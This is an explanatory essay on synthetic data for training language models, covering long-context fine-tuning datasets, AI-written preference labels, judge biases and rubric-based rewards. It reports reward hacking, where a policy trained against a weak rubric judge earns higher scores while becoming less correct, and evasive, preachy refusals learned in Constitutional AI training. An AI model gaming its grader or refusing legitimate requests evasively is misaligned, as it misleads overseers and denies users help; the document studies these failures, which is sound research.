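Meta found that SFT on short examples alone made Llama 3 much worse at long inputs, and that adding 0.1% synthetic long examples gave the best balance between short and long tasks. But for ProLong, a family of long-context models from 2024, even 1% synthetic long data lowered results, so the final SFT data contained only short instructions. *Instella* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports using synthetic long examples for Instella-Long, as Meta did for Llama 3, because so few real ones could be found.

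| | Llama 3 | ProLong | Instella-Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original context length | 8K | 8K | 4K |
| Long-text training before SFT | Extended to 128K | 40 billion tokens, up to 512K | 40 billion tokens, up to 256K |
| Synthetic long examples in SFT | 0.1% | None | Included |

Enough earlier training on long texts might explain why a model doesn't need long examples in SFT. But Llama 3 could already handle long inputs after pretraining, and SFT on short examples reduced that ability. Liu and colleagues used ProLong's collection of long texts and the same number of tokens, and still added synthetic examples. Their model, Instella-Long, is competitive with similar open models on HELMET, a set of long-context tests, but that result reflects the whole training process, so it isn't evidence that the synthetic examples helped.

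Differences between base models don't explain the disagreement either, because a single base model can produce both results. When Zhu and colleagues added LongAlign, a public dataset of synthetic long examples, to the short data for Llama 3.1 8B, the average score fell from 23.4 to 19.6. Adding LongAlpaca, another public dataset, instead raised it only to 24.0. If they had tested only those two datasets, they would have agreed with ProLong's developers, but context synthesis raised the average to 38.6. The quality of the examples and their similarity to the test matter.

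The choice of test can also change which dataset looks best. *LongForge* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model separately on each of seven public datasets of synthetic long examples. The LongFaith dataset gave the best result of the seven on HELMET but the second worst on LongBench.

Meta's result best fits the explanation that some short instruction data damages long-context ability and a few long examples repair it. Zhu and colleagues saw similar damage in an earlier experiment in which Llama 2 had to find codes hidden in long texts. After SFT on short chats, the model did worse than the base model on three of four versions of the task as the texts grew longer. Adding 800 examples of the task fixed this, even when their distracting text was only about 1,000 tokens long. Accuracy then stayed above 90% on inputs of 32,000 tokens. ProLong's short instructions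 may have done less damage, leaving little to repair. A direct test would need Meta's instruction data, which Meta has not released.

The percentages are also hard to compare, because a share of examples is very different from a share of tokens. If one example in a thousand has 40,000 tokens and the others have 800 each, the long one is 0.1% of the examples but almost 5% of the tokens.

A developer has to test long examples with their own short data, starting with a small share of long examples. Preference data may not need long examples. Meta found that DPO on short pairs did not harm long-context performance if the model already handled long inputs well after SFT.

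### An audit of seven datasets

In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published an audit of what synthetic long examples contain. They took 1,000 examples from each of the seven datasets and were able to analyse 6,834. A program split every document into chunks of up to 1,200 characters. A model then searched each chunk for passages that supported the answer, linked these passages to the answer's sentences, and judged whether each step of reasoning followed. From these links, a program calculated four measures:

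- Breadth is the number of separate passages the answer uses.
- Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain from a passage to the conclusion, leaving out steps that only reword something.
- Correctness is the share of reasoning steps that follow from their inputs.
- Completeness is the share of the question's parts that the answer addresses.

Suppose a tenant asks whether any rent is due for April. One passage says the tenant gave notice on 10 March, another that the lease requires a month's notice, and a third that rent is due in full for any month that has begun. The answer says, "The lease ended on 10 April. You therefore owe rent for all of April." The breadth is 3 and the depth is 2. If the answer gave only the conclusion, the depth would be 1. If the end date were wrong but the second sentence still followed, the correctness would be 50%.

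On average, the answers in the seven datasets used passages from 12.1% of the document's chunks. In 43.4% of the examples, the answer included no intermediate reasoning, and 23.3% of all reasoning steps were unsupported.

The amount of evidence also barely grew with the length of the document. Chen and colleagues fitted the relation

E ∝ L^0.15,

where E is the number of chunks that supply evidence and L is the number of chunks in the document. A document ten times longer therefore supplies 10^0.15, or about 1.4, times as much evidence. If an answer uses 4 chunks of a 20-chunk document, a typical answer about a 200-chunk document uses 5.6. The share falls from 20% to 2.8%.

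The low exponent is acceptable for many real questions about long documents. The tenant's question, for example, needs the same three passages whether the lease has 10 pages or 100. But the low exponent is a problem for tasks in which the evidence grows with the document, such as listing every payment that a contract requires, because a model trained on these datasets gets little practice at them.

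Unsupported steps are a more obvious fault, if the automatic judgements are right. Two PhD students who work on long-context models independently checked 346 of the examples. They worked out each measure from the stored passages and links, then compared it with the automatic value. The stricter student found at most a minor difference in 99.7% of cases for breadth, 97.4% for depth, 98.0% for completeness and 89.6% for correctness.

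Agreement on individual reasoning steps was 92.8%. Even if every disputed step were supported, about 16% of all steps would still be unsupported. The audit is weaker on evidence the model missed, because the students worked from the passages the model had found and probably did not reread whole documents.

### Making the examples wider and deeper

Chen and colleagues then used the same measures to make new data. A model reads a whole document and writes five questions that should each require several passages and several steps, and overlap as little as possible in the evidence they need. The model answers the questions, and the analysis checks the answers for correctness and completeness. If an answer fails, the model gets a list of the unsupported steps or unanswered parts and tries again, up to three times. The model passed on the first attempt for 87.5% of the questions, and for 99.2%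 after retries. In the seven older datasets, 55.5% of the examples would have passed.

Each accepted example took about 137 model calls, few of them for writing. Analysis took 135, mostly to search every chunk for evidence. A pipeline that starts from a known passage avoids this search, but it can't detect whether another passage contradicts the answer.

The team built two training sets. LongForge-1 uses one question per document and favours broader, deeper answers. LongForge-N puts all the accepted questions about a document into one conversation, which raises the share of chunks used from about 10% to 52%. The table compares these sets with the seven older ones. Each score is an average over six long-context benchmarks after training on 2,048 examples.

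| Training data | Average breadth | Examples with no intermediate reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEALONG | 4.1 | 39.8% | 35.7 | 41.0 |
| LongFaith | 3.5 | 27.4% | 36.5 | 49.5 |
| LongAlpaca | 11.2 | 34.5% | 40.4 | 51.6 |
| LongAlign | 6.3 | 48.3% | 41.3 | 50.3 |
| LongReward | 12.4 | 54.4% | 43.5 | 52.9 |
| LongMIT | 6.4 | 51.2% | 44.3 | 51.8 |
| LongMagpie | 6.5 | 48.6% | 45.9 | 54.7 |
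| LongForge-1 | 12.2 | 15.4% | 48.9 | 56.9 |
| LongForge-N | 95.5 | 1.5% | 50.6 | 57.9 |

The new sets beat LongMagpie, the best of the older ones, by 2.2 to 4.7 points. To isolate the effect of breadth and depth, Chen and colleagues chose a third set from the same pool of accepted questions, with breadth and depth closer to those of the older datasets. The Qwen model scored 55.7 when trained on this set, 1.2 points lower than when trained on LongForge-1. So breadth and depth account for about half of LongForge-1's 2.2-point lead over LongMagpie on that model. The rest may have come from the correctness check or from using a better model to write the answers.

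Among the older datasets, the audit's measures are a poor guide to which one works best. LongFaith has the most written reasoning of the seven but scores near the bottom. LongMagpie gave the best results, even though more than half of the reasoning steps are unsupported in 29% of its examples. LongAlign did worse despite having the highest average correctness. LongMagpie's answers are about three times as long as those in the other six, which may have helped because the base models had to learn from these examples how to answer at all. A developer has to train a model on a dataset to learn how much the flaws found in the audit matter.

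The high correctness of the new data, about 92%, also needs a separate check. The same automatic analysis selected the answers and then graded them, so a wrong answer it selected by mistake could also be graded as correct. The human audit covered only the older datasets.

### Whole works and missing clauses

Synthetic data works well for teaching a model to find a stated fact in a long document. It also works for teaching a model to combine a few stated facts, although the comparison with human annotation still showed a gap on questions about several documents. In both tasks the answer depends on particular passages, so a pipeline can generate examples from those passages or check examples against them.

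A judgement about a whole work depends on the full text rather than a few passages. An editor who thinks a novel's ending comes too suddenly has weighed it against everything before it. LongForge-N's questions together cover about half of each document, but no single answer has to combine all that evidence. Summaries of summaries cover the whole document, but they may lose the details that the editor's judgement depends on. Even if the summaries kept those details, there is no reference answer for whether the ending works.

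Omissions in a document are difficult because a pipeline has no passage to pick out. If a tenant asks whether a lease is safe to sign, a good answer may be that nothing in it makes the landlord responsible for repairs. LongForge's completeness measure would not detect if the answer left this out, because the question doesn't mention repairs.

A developer could create omissions by deleting a clause and asking what is missing, much as Meta did with code files. The correct answer would be known, and the method is probably worth trying. But a deletion often leaves traces, such as a gap in the numbering or a reference to the missing clause, and a model could learn to detect those. A lease whose author never thought about repairs has no such traces, so someone who knows leases has to notice the omission and decide whether it matters. Lawyers already do this when they review contracts for clients.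 Where the clients allow it, using the lawyers' existing comments as labels may be cheaper than paying annotators to read the same contracts again.

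## Preference labels

Unlike finding a missing clause, choosing the more helpful of two chat responses usually doesn't take a lawyer. A model judge can make that choice far more cheaply than a human annotator, and its labels are useful if a model trained on them performs as well as one trained on human choices.

### How a judge labels a pair

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, had Google's PaLM 2 models choose between summaries of Reddit posts. The author of one post has adopted kittens that turned out to have a parasite, and wants the agency to refund the fee. A judge can label a pair of summaries like this:

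1. A model writes two responses. Summary A names the parasite, mentions that the agency had refused liability for vet bills, and asks how to get the fee back. Summary B says only that the kittens have a parasite and that the author would like a refund.
2. The developer states the criterion in the judge's prompt. Here, a good summary is coherent and accurate, and covers the important information.
3. The judge explains its reasoning and chooses, once with A shown first and once with B shown first. Suppose it gives A a probability of 90% in the first order and 70% in the other. The average is 80%.
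4. The developer can repeat the question and take the average or the majority, because a judge that samples its words at random may reason differently each time.
5. A reward model learns from the label. To match 80%, it has to score A about 1.4 points above B, since σ(1.4) is about 0.8. For DPO, A becomes the chosen response and B the rejected one.

PaLM 2 chose A and judged it accurate, although Lee and colleagues describe the parasite's name as a hallucination. The label may still be right because A covers more of the post, but PaLM 2 missed the error.

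### Constitutional AI

Lambert calls Constitutional AI the earliest documented large-scale use of synthetic data in RL from human feedback. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic used the method to train a harmless assistant without human labels for harmlessness. The researchers wrote 16 principles, which models applied in two stages.

The first stage produces demonstrations. In one example, the prompt is a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and a model trained only to be helpful recommends an app. The model is then prompted to identify what is harmful about its response, and it generates a critique saying that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. Prompted to rewrite the response, it generates one that advises against hacking. The pipeline makes four such revisions per prompt, drawing a principle at random each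 time. SFT then trains a base model on the revisions, along with ordinary helpful responses to keep it useful. The critiques were sometimes inaccurate or overstated, and large models revised almost as well without them.

The second stage produces preference labels. The model from the first stage writes two responses to each harmful prompt, and a judge chooses between them according to one of the principles. Under one principle, the judge picks the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The judge's probabilities become the labels for training a reward model, which is then used for RL. When the judge reasoned in writing first, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and the trained model's responses became more extreme. Limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60% fixed this.

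The judge supplied 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, but people supplied all 135,296 helpfulness comparisons. People also wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and a model wrote the other 140,335.

In tests with crowdworkers, the resulting model was less harmful than one trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness, and equally helpful. But the comparison was uneven, because the model trained on human labels was judged by a criterion its annotators had never seen. Anthropic had simply asked those annotators to choose the more harmless response, and they often chose evasive ones such as "I can't answer that". For the final tests, Bai and colleagues told crowdworkers to prefer a response that explains its objection. Human labels made under the better instructions might have worked just as well, but rewriting a few principles is far quicker than collecting new labels.

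Too much RL with the synthetic labels also made the model preachy, and it added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to harmful prompts.

### Replacing all the labels

Lee and colleagues also replaced the human labels for helpfulness. They trained PaLM 2 Extra-Small on summarization, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, once with human labels and once with labels from the much larger PaLM 2 Large. Human raters then ranked the responses.

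| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI labels preferred to SFT alone | 71% | 63% |
| Human labels preferred to SFT alone | 73% | 64% |
| AI labels preferred to human labels | 50% | 52% |

None of the differences in the table between AI and human labels is statistically significant. For harmless dialogue, raters judged each response separately and found 88% harmless with AI labels, 76% with human labels and 64% with SFT alone.

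The judge didn't have to be larger than the model being trained. When PaLM 2 Extra-Small labelled the summaries, raters preferred the trained model to SFT alone 68% of the time, which is not significantly below the 71% with the large judge. In another experiment, on helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting model were identical. The judge scored each response from 1 to 10, RL used the score directly as the reward, and raters preferred the resulting model to the starting model 66% of the time. This is the kind of generation–verification gap that Song and colleagues measured on maths problems.

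The small judge's success is surprising because it matched the human labels on only 62.7% of summary pairs, compared with 78.0% for the large one. A reward model learns from many pairs, so scattered mistakes probably cancel out. But higher agreement can still help. In a separate test, Lee and colleagues raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0% by changing only the judge's prompt, and raters preferred the model trained on the better labels 59% of the time. A developer therefore can't predict the trained model's quality from the judge's agreement rate alone.

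These results made a strong early case for full replacement, at least for short texts and small models. On a fourth dataset, Stanford Human Preferences, neither kind of label meaningfully improved on SFT after the team corrected for length. The team still regards trained human experts as the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.

### Which prompts the judge gets right

An average agreement rate can hide prompts on which the judge does no better than chance. *HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) trained a chat model at Tencent with GPT-3.5 as the judge. Human evaluators preferred the model's responses more often after training, but the share they found satisfactory fell by 4.6 percentage points, or 11 responses on 240 test prompts.

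To find the cause, the team had people check about 500 of the judge's labels for each main kind of prompt.

| Prompt | Judge alone | Judge with reference answers |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 48.1% | 82.2% |
| Mathematics | 55.6% | 80.0% |
| Open questions | 78.1% | Not used |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 56.6% | Not used |

The judge tended to favor detailed, attractive responses whether or not they were correct. The reward model learned this preference, so training improved the style of the responses but made some of them less accurate. The fix was to check final answers against a reference answer first. A correct response then always beat an incorrect one, the judge compared reasoning only when both were correct, and pairs of incorrect responses were excluded. With these labels, satisfaction rose by 2.1 points instead of falling.

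Lambert considers models such as GPT-3.5 too unreliable to supervise training, and newer judges are still uneven. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with experts on responses averaging more than 9,000 tokens. The figures below are percentages of correct verdicts. Where experts could declare a tie, the judge also had to identify ties, so guessing doesn't always score 50%.

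| What the judge decides | GPT-5.2 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a long analysis reaches the right answer | 70.9 | 59.8 | 61.7 |
| The same, with a reference answer | 82.3 | 89.2 | 82.3 |
| Which scientific survey has better content | 32.9 | 78.5 | 75.2 |
| Which piece of creative writing is better | 52.7 | 58.4 | 59.1 |
| Which medical review offers more insight | 41.1 | 46.1 | 50.6 |

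Reference answers again helped a great deal with correctness. GPT-5.2 was the best of the three at checking analyses without a reference and by far the worst at comparing surveys, so a developer can't choose a judge by its general ability. The low scores for creative writing fit *Beyond Correctness* (2025), in which 14 language models averaged 53.9% on such pairs. *LitBench* (2025) concludes more favourably that the strongest judges come close to models trained specifically to evaluate stories.

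LLM judges do better on everyday chat. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) cites a well-known result that strong judges agree with people more than 80% of the time. Agreement is lower on complex work, even for recent models. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collects votes through a website where users submit their own data and choose between two complete analyses without knowing which models wrote them. On 500 of these pairs, GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and MiMo V2.6 Pro each agreed with the user 66 to 67% of the time.

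### How often people agree with each other

Whether an agreement rate of 67% is good depends on how often people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a judge and human annotators decided whether responses broke particular rules. The judge agreed with the annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time, so the judge was almost as good as another annotator. DSArena has no such baseline because only one user voted on each pair. Its disagreements may come from the judges' mistakes or from differences in users' tastes.

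The two rates also have to measure the same thing. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people agreed on which of two arguments was more persuasive 56.0% of the time, while a judge agreed with the majority of people 72.0% of the time. Much of this difference could arise even if the judge were no better than a person, because a majority's choice varies less than one person's. If everyone independently picks the more popular response 80% of the time, two people agree on 68% of pairs, but one person agrees with the majority of three others on 74%.

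A fairer method is to remove one person from the group and compare both that person and the judge with everyone else. The judge in *STATe-of-Thoughts* passes this test. In 84.1% of comparisons, it agreed with the others at least as often as the removed person did.

He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, applied a similar test to ratings of code summaries, descriptions of code changes, and code readability. The best judges from the original studies all scored below a single person overall. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 were not consistently better. The ratings were on a scale, so the result may not apply exactly to preference pairs.

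Judges can also appear to outperform people on the items that people disagree about most. If a researcher selects items because three raters disagreed about them, those raters will necessarily show low agreement, while the judge's ratings did not affect the selection. When He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's place, that person showed the same apparent advantage on disputed code summaries.

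Selecting easy items creates the opposite problem. Lee and colleagues compare their judge's 78% agreement with people on summaries to an estimated 73 to 77% agreement between people. But they kept only the pairs where the human annotator was highly confident, and people would probably agree with each other more often on those pairs too.

### Errors that a judge repeats

Judges can favour a response because of its position. Lee and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and counted how often the judge chose the same position twice. PaLM 2 Large did so for 18% of pairs, nearly always choosing the first. PaLM 2 Extra-Small did so for 56%, nearly always choosing the second. Averaging the two orders turns most of these verdicts into near-ties, so the main remaining problem is wasted pairs. If a developer shows each pair in only one order, the labels partly reflect that order.

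Length is harder to correct for, because swapping the order of the responses doesn't change which one is longer. In *DSArena*, the three judges chose the analysis with more pages 57.6% of the time on average. Some of that preference may be justified, since a longer analysis can be more thorough. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, training on a judge's labels lengthened summaries from an average of 132 characters after SFT alone to 164, but training on human labels lengthened them nearly as much, to 161.

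LLM judges also favour their own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites evidence that they recognise it. It also cites later work that links the preference to how familiar the text is, whether or not the same model family wrote it. A judge's win rate for its own responses doesn't measure the bias, because those responses may be better. If a judge chose its own responses in 60% of pairs and people chose them in 55%, the judge's excess over people would be 5 points.

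This bias matters most when the two responses come from different models. In Constitutional AI, one model wrote both responses, so a judge's bias toward that model's style would have helped both about equally. Li and colleagues instead used GPT-3.5 to rank nine responses per prompt, some from the model in training and similar models, and others from models including ChatGPT and GPT-4. Any bias GPT-3.5 had toward the style of OpenAI's models would have affected the labels.

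The generator and the judge can also be related through training. Suppose a developer uses one model to write the SFT responses and later to judge preference pairs. The model trained on those responses has learned to write like the judge, so the judge may rate it above an equally good model trained on another model's responses. If the same judge runs the final evaluation, its bias looks like an improvement in the trained model. Chen and colleagues raise a similar objection to a benchmark for long responses, because most of the labels it treats as correct come from a language model. A judge could score well on it by sharing that model's biases.

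Using a judge from another company reduces this risk but may not remove it, because the same writing may be familiar to models trained on similar text. Human raters outside the process are a better check. In the study by Lee and colleagues, such raters confirmed an improvement on helpful dialogue even though the judge and the starting model were the same.

### Why more votes cure noise but not bias

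Lambert's rule of thumb, that human labels are noisier and synthetic ones more biased, matters because the two kinds of error respond differently to more data. For the average of n independent labels,

expected squared error = bias² + variance/n.

More labels shrink the second term and leave the first unchanged.

Suppose each annotator picks the better response 70% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of 25 about 98%. But suppose a judge is biased toward long responses and picks the shorter one only 20% of the time when it is better. On those pairs, a majority of three votes from the judge is right 10% of the time, and a majority of 25 almost never.

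The same applies when each pair has only one label. Another 10,000 pairs from a judge biased toward long responses will only strengthen the reward model's bias toward length.

Experiments with repeated votes fit this account. Bai and colleagues got a small improvement from averaging five samples of the judge's reasoning, but Lee and colleagues found that averaging lowered agreement with people. Their judge agreed with people on 78.0% of summary pairs when it always took its most likely next word, and on between 72.8% and 76.2% when they averaged 16 random samples. Going from 4 samples to 16 changed agreement by at most 0.4 points. In one random sample for the kitten post, the judge chose Summary B and praised it for naming the parasite, which only Summary A does. Random sampling added errors like this, and averaging did not fully remove them.

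A judge can therefore be very consistent and still be wrong. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes two small judges whose verdicts were highly repeatable but correlated only weakly with a human panel's. Noisy human labels don't always explain such a result. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), which also tests two small judges, nine people's scores had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another.

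Combining votes from different judges can reduce bias if the judges lean in different directions. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a result that a panel of small judges from several model families can match human ratings better than one large judge. But adding a weak judge can lower the panel's agreement with humans. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority of three experts 75.3% of the time, Gemini-2.5-Pro 73.9% and Claude-4-Sonnet 50.0%, while the majority vote of the three models agreed 69.2% of the time. These figures are rough because they come from only 100 samples.

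### Human labels reward style too

An obvious objection to Lambert's rule is that people have systematic biases too. Anthropic's annotators rewarded evasive responses often enough that the model learned to be evasive. Raters preferred the model trained on human labels to SFT alone 73% of the time, but Lee and colleagues estimated that this would fall to 61% if the summaries were equally long. Annotators who can't check a claim may also judge it by how assertive it sounds. The model trained on human labels once stated that a post's writer was 20 years old, which was plausible but not in the post. This example may not be typical, because a blind comparison of 70 summaries found no significant difference in accuracy between human and AI labels.

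Appearance may even influence current judges less than it influences people. In *DSArena*, users chose the analysis with more figures 69.7% of the time, and the judges did so 56.7% of the time. The judges more often chose analyses that had used more tools, and they emphasized validation and statistical support in their explanations. In 37 pairs, the judges agreed that one analysis had better charts and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct one 40.5% of the time, while the three judges chose it 67.6 to 78.4% of the time.

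These figures favour the judges somewhat, because the judges themselves decided which analysis was more correct. The 500 pairs may also be unusual, since users chose the analysis with more pages in 68.9% of them but in only 50.4% of all votes on the site. The direction of the result is still plausible, because a user looking for the main finding may not check the statistics behind it.

Whether human labels are biased therefore depends on what the developer wants to measure. If the aim is to predict which analysis users will choose, their liking for charts is part of the right answer, and a judge that ignores charts is biased. If the aim is a correct analysis, that liking biases the labels, and collecting more votes won't fix it. Li and colleagues' experiment shows why a developer should measure both. Its evaluators preferred the new model's responses more often but found fewer of them satisfactory.

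### What only users can supply

A judge model needs a criterion, and sometimes a developer can't write one without asking the people concerned. Suppose a clinic wants to know whether its patients would rather read one clear recommendation or three options with their risks. A judge's prediction would be based on patients in general, and this clinic's patients may differ even if five judges agree. Once the clinic has asked a sample of patients, it can put their answer in the judge's prompt and use the judge to label thousands of pairs.

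Human labels from the wrong population don't solve the problem either. The labels in *LitBench* come from Reddit upvotes, so they reflect the shared taste of the people who vote there. A publisher whose readers have different tastes would need to collect labels from those readers.

Some preference labels record one person's preferences. *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-judge for Personalized Creative Judgment* (Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) trained LLM judges to predict how individual experts would rate stories on qualities such as originality. Its method predicted these ratings better than ordinary SFT, especially where the experts disagreed, but it still needed each expert's own ratings to start with.

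Users' actions also reveal their preferences. On DSArena, a user can stop one model's analysis after the other has finished, and 80.6% of these stops came within ten minutes. A judge that compares two finished reports never has to wait for either. This may be why users chose the faster analysis 37.4% of the time, while the judges chose it only 31.1% of the time. A developer could tell the judge to penalise slow work, but would need data on users' behaviour to know how large the penalty should be.

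### Do companies still collect human preferences?

Lambert reports that the companies do buy human labels. In *Lecture 7*, he recalls that early studies claimed AI feedback could fully replace human labels, especially for chat, while later studies got the best results by sending the hard cases to people. He says no study has found the right balance of human and AI labels across all domains. Lambert is an informed observer, but he gives no figures for how much the companies buy.

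The continued collection of human preference data does not prove that human choices make better labels. Lambert suggests that some of the data's value may come from the prompts included with it, or from implicit feedback, meaning what users' behaviour shows about their preferences. A company could keep either of these and use a judge for the labelling. It could also collect human preferences from its own users instead of hiring annotators. DSArena gathered 2,038 votes from 779 users in four months this way, and Sun and colleagues propose using them to train reward models.

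## Open-ended writing, advice and professional judgement

A supplier sold a baker a faulty oven and now offers her $32,000 to drop her claim, if she accepts by 14 March. At trial she would have a 60% chance of winning $70,000 and would pay $12,000 in legal fees, win or lose, so a trial is worth 0.6 × $70,000 − $12,000 = $30,000 on average. A clause in the settlement also releases the supplier from all other claims, including warranty claims on two more ovens in her bakery. She asks her lawyer what to do.

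A model can quickly write a thousand letters of advice. To train on them, a developer has to know which ones are good, and no program can decide that.

### Why the letter is hard to label

There is no single right letter to compare with. One good letter recommends accepting the offer if the supplier removes the clause. Another recommends asking for $40,000 first, and a third explains both choices because the baker has said she wants to decide for herself. Scoring letters by their similarity to any one of these would not work, because a copy with the wrong deadline would score almost perfectly.

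Lawyers may also disagree about which letter is best, and their disagreement can be informative. If one recommends accepting because the baker needs cash and another recommends bargaining because the supplier looks nervous, the right advice depends on how badly she needs the money, which a majority vote would hide. Synthetic data already did worse on subjective classification in the experiment by Li and colleagues, and a letter leaves much more room for disagreement than a one-word label.

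*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai et al., 2025) collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 responses to open-ended prompts, and 25 preferences for each of 500 pairs. Annotators often disagreed, and scores from reward models and judges tracked the average human rating less well on the responses that people disagreed about and on responses of similar quality. Some of this drop is probably statistical, because small differences between average ratings are mostly noise, which any rater would struggle to predict. Even so, if people like two letters equally and a reward model scores one higher, RL will push the model being trained towards that one for no good reason.

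The quality of advice may become clear only later, or never. If the baker settles, nobody finds out what would have happened at trial. If she goes to trial and loses, the advice may still have been sound, because a 60% chance of winning still means losing four times in ten. The release clause may not matter until another oven breaks two years later. The baker is the easiest person to ask for a rating, but on the day the letter arrives she can judge only whether it is clear and reassuring. Another lawyer could spot the missing clause, but would have to read the settlement as well as the letter.

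A judge model costs far less than a second lawyer, but it may miss the same things as the generator. If both were trained on settlement letters that mostly discuss the amount, the generator might leave out the release clause and the judge might still rate the letter as complete. Having the judge compare two letters in both orders corrects for position bias, but it doesn't help when both letters omit the clause. In mathematics, a reference answer would expose a mistake that both models make.

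### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric replaces one large question about quality with several small ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics for RL in medicine and science:

1. A model writes 7 to 20 criteria for one prompt.
2. Each criterion gets a weight: 1.0 if it is essential, 0.7 if important and 0.3 if optional. Pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid, get 0.9, and a response earns the points by avoiding the mistake.
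3. The model in training writes 16 responses, and a judge decides which criteria each response meets.
4. The reward is r = Σwⱼcⱼ / Σwⱼ, where wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 if not.
5. RL uses this reward as it would use a checker's.

The table applies these weights to two letters to the baker. Letter A is four pages long, has its recommendation to accept on the last page, and falsely assures her that the warranty on her other ovens will continue. Letter B is one page long and recommends accepting only if the supplier removes the release clause.

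| Criterion | Weight | Letter A | Letter B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends what to do about the offer | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| States the amount and the deadline | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Compares the offer with the likely result of a trial | 0.7 | Met | Met |
| Explains why a trial is uncertain | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Mentions that the money may be taxable | 0.3 | Met | Not met |
| Avoids promising a result at trial | 0.9 | Met | Met |
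| Reward | | 4.6/4.6 = 1.00 | 3.6/4.6 = 0.78 |

The baker could lose her warranty because of Letter A, yet RL would make letters like it more likely. The judge's verdicts in the table are all correct, so the fault is in the rubric. Adding an essential criterion for pointing out the release clause only ties the letters at 4.6/5.6 = 0.82. Also adding a pitfall for false statements about the warranty lowers Letter A to 4.6/6.5 = 0.71 and raises Letter B to 5.5/6.5 = 0.85. But whoever adds these criteria must already know that the clause matters, and the baker is paying her lawyer largely for that knowledge.

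### Rubrics from physicians and from models

Gunjal and colleagues had GPT-4o write rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, working from reference answers. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 mEq, but the reference answer recommends about 150 mEq because correcting the acidity too quickly is dangerous. The rubric has criteria for the formula, the lower dose and the reason for it. If the reference answer had given a wrong dose, the rubric would have included it too.

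The team trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and tested it on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 clinical conversations with criteria written by physicians. In the best version, the judge gave one overall score based on the rubric instead of adding up the weights. This model scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than one trained on the judge's scores without a rubric. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as whether the response is concise, did worse than rubrics written for each question.

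The team also used the physicians' criteria to compare expert-written rubrics directly with model-written ones, training on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts and testing on another 1,000.

| Training signal | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| SFT on expert answers | 20.4% |
| Judge's score alone | 23.9% |
| Judge's score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
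| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

At least on this test, a model can therefore replace the physicians who write the criteria if it has a good answer to work from. Rubrics written without one were hardly better than having the judge compare responses directly with the reference answer. A stronger model may need less help writing rubrics. In a related test, GPT-4o's rubrics gave 34.2% without reference answers, close to the physicians' result.

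Models were less useful for writing pitfalls. Removing all the pitfalls from the rubrics left the score unchanged at 37.2%. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that writing effective pitfalls requires anticipating how a model will fail, which often takes human intuition and knowledge of the field. In the baker's rubric, the writer would have to anticipate the false assurance about the warranty.

GPT-4o-mini graded both the training and the tests, so its biases may account for some of the improvement in the main results.

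### Higher scores for worse answers

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), a later study from the same company, Scale AI, tested for this. It trained a similar Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which had no part in the training, graded the same responses with the same rubrics.

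Every 25 training steps, the team calculated the share of criteria newly marked as met by the training judge that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini, the weak judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. On HealthBench, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving when training ended.

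The judges' errors fell into three groups of similar size. With the baker's letter, a judge might accept the amount without the deadline when the criterion asks for both. It might count a mention of "the usual terms" as a warning about the release clause. Or it might accept a general paragraph about warranties in place of the specific point about her ovens. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the three groups made up nearly the same share of each judge's errors.

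The problem that Letter A illustrates persisted with a better judge. The panel of three models compared answers to medical questions from the original model and from the model trained with the strong judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness.

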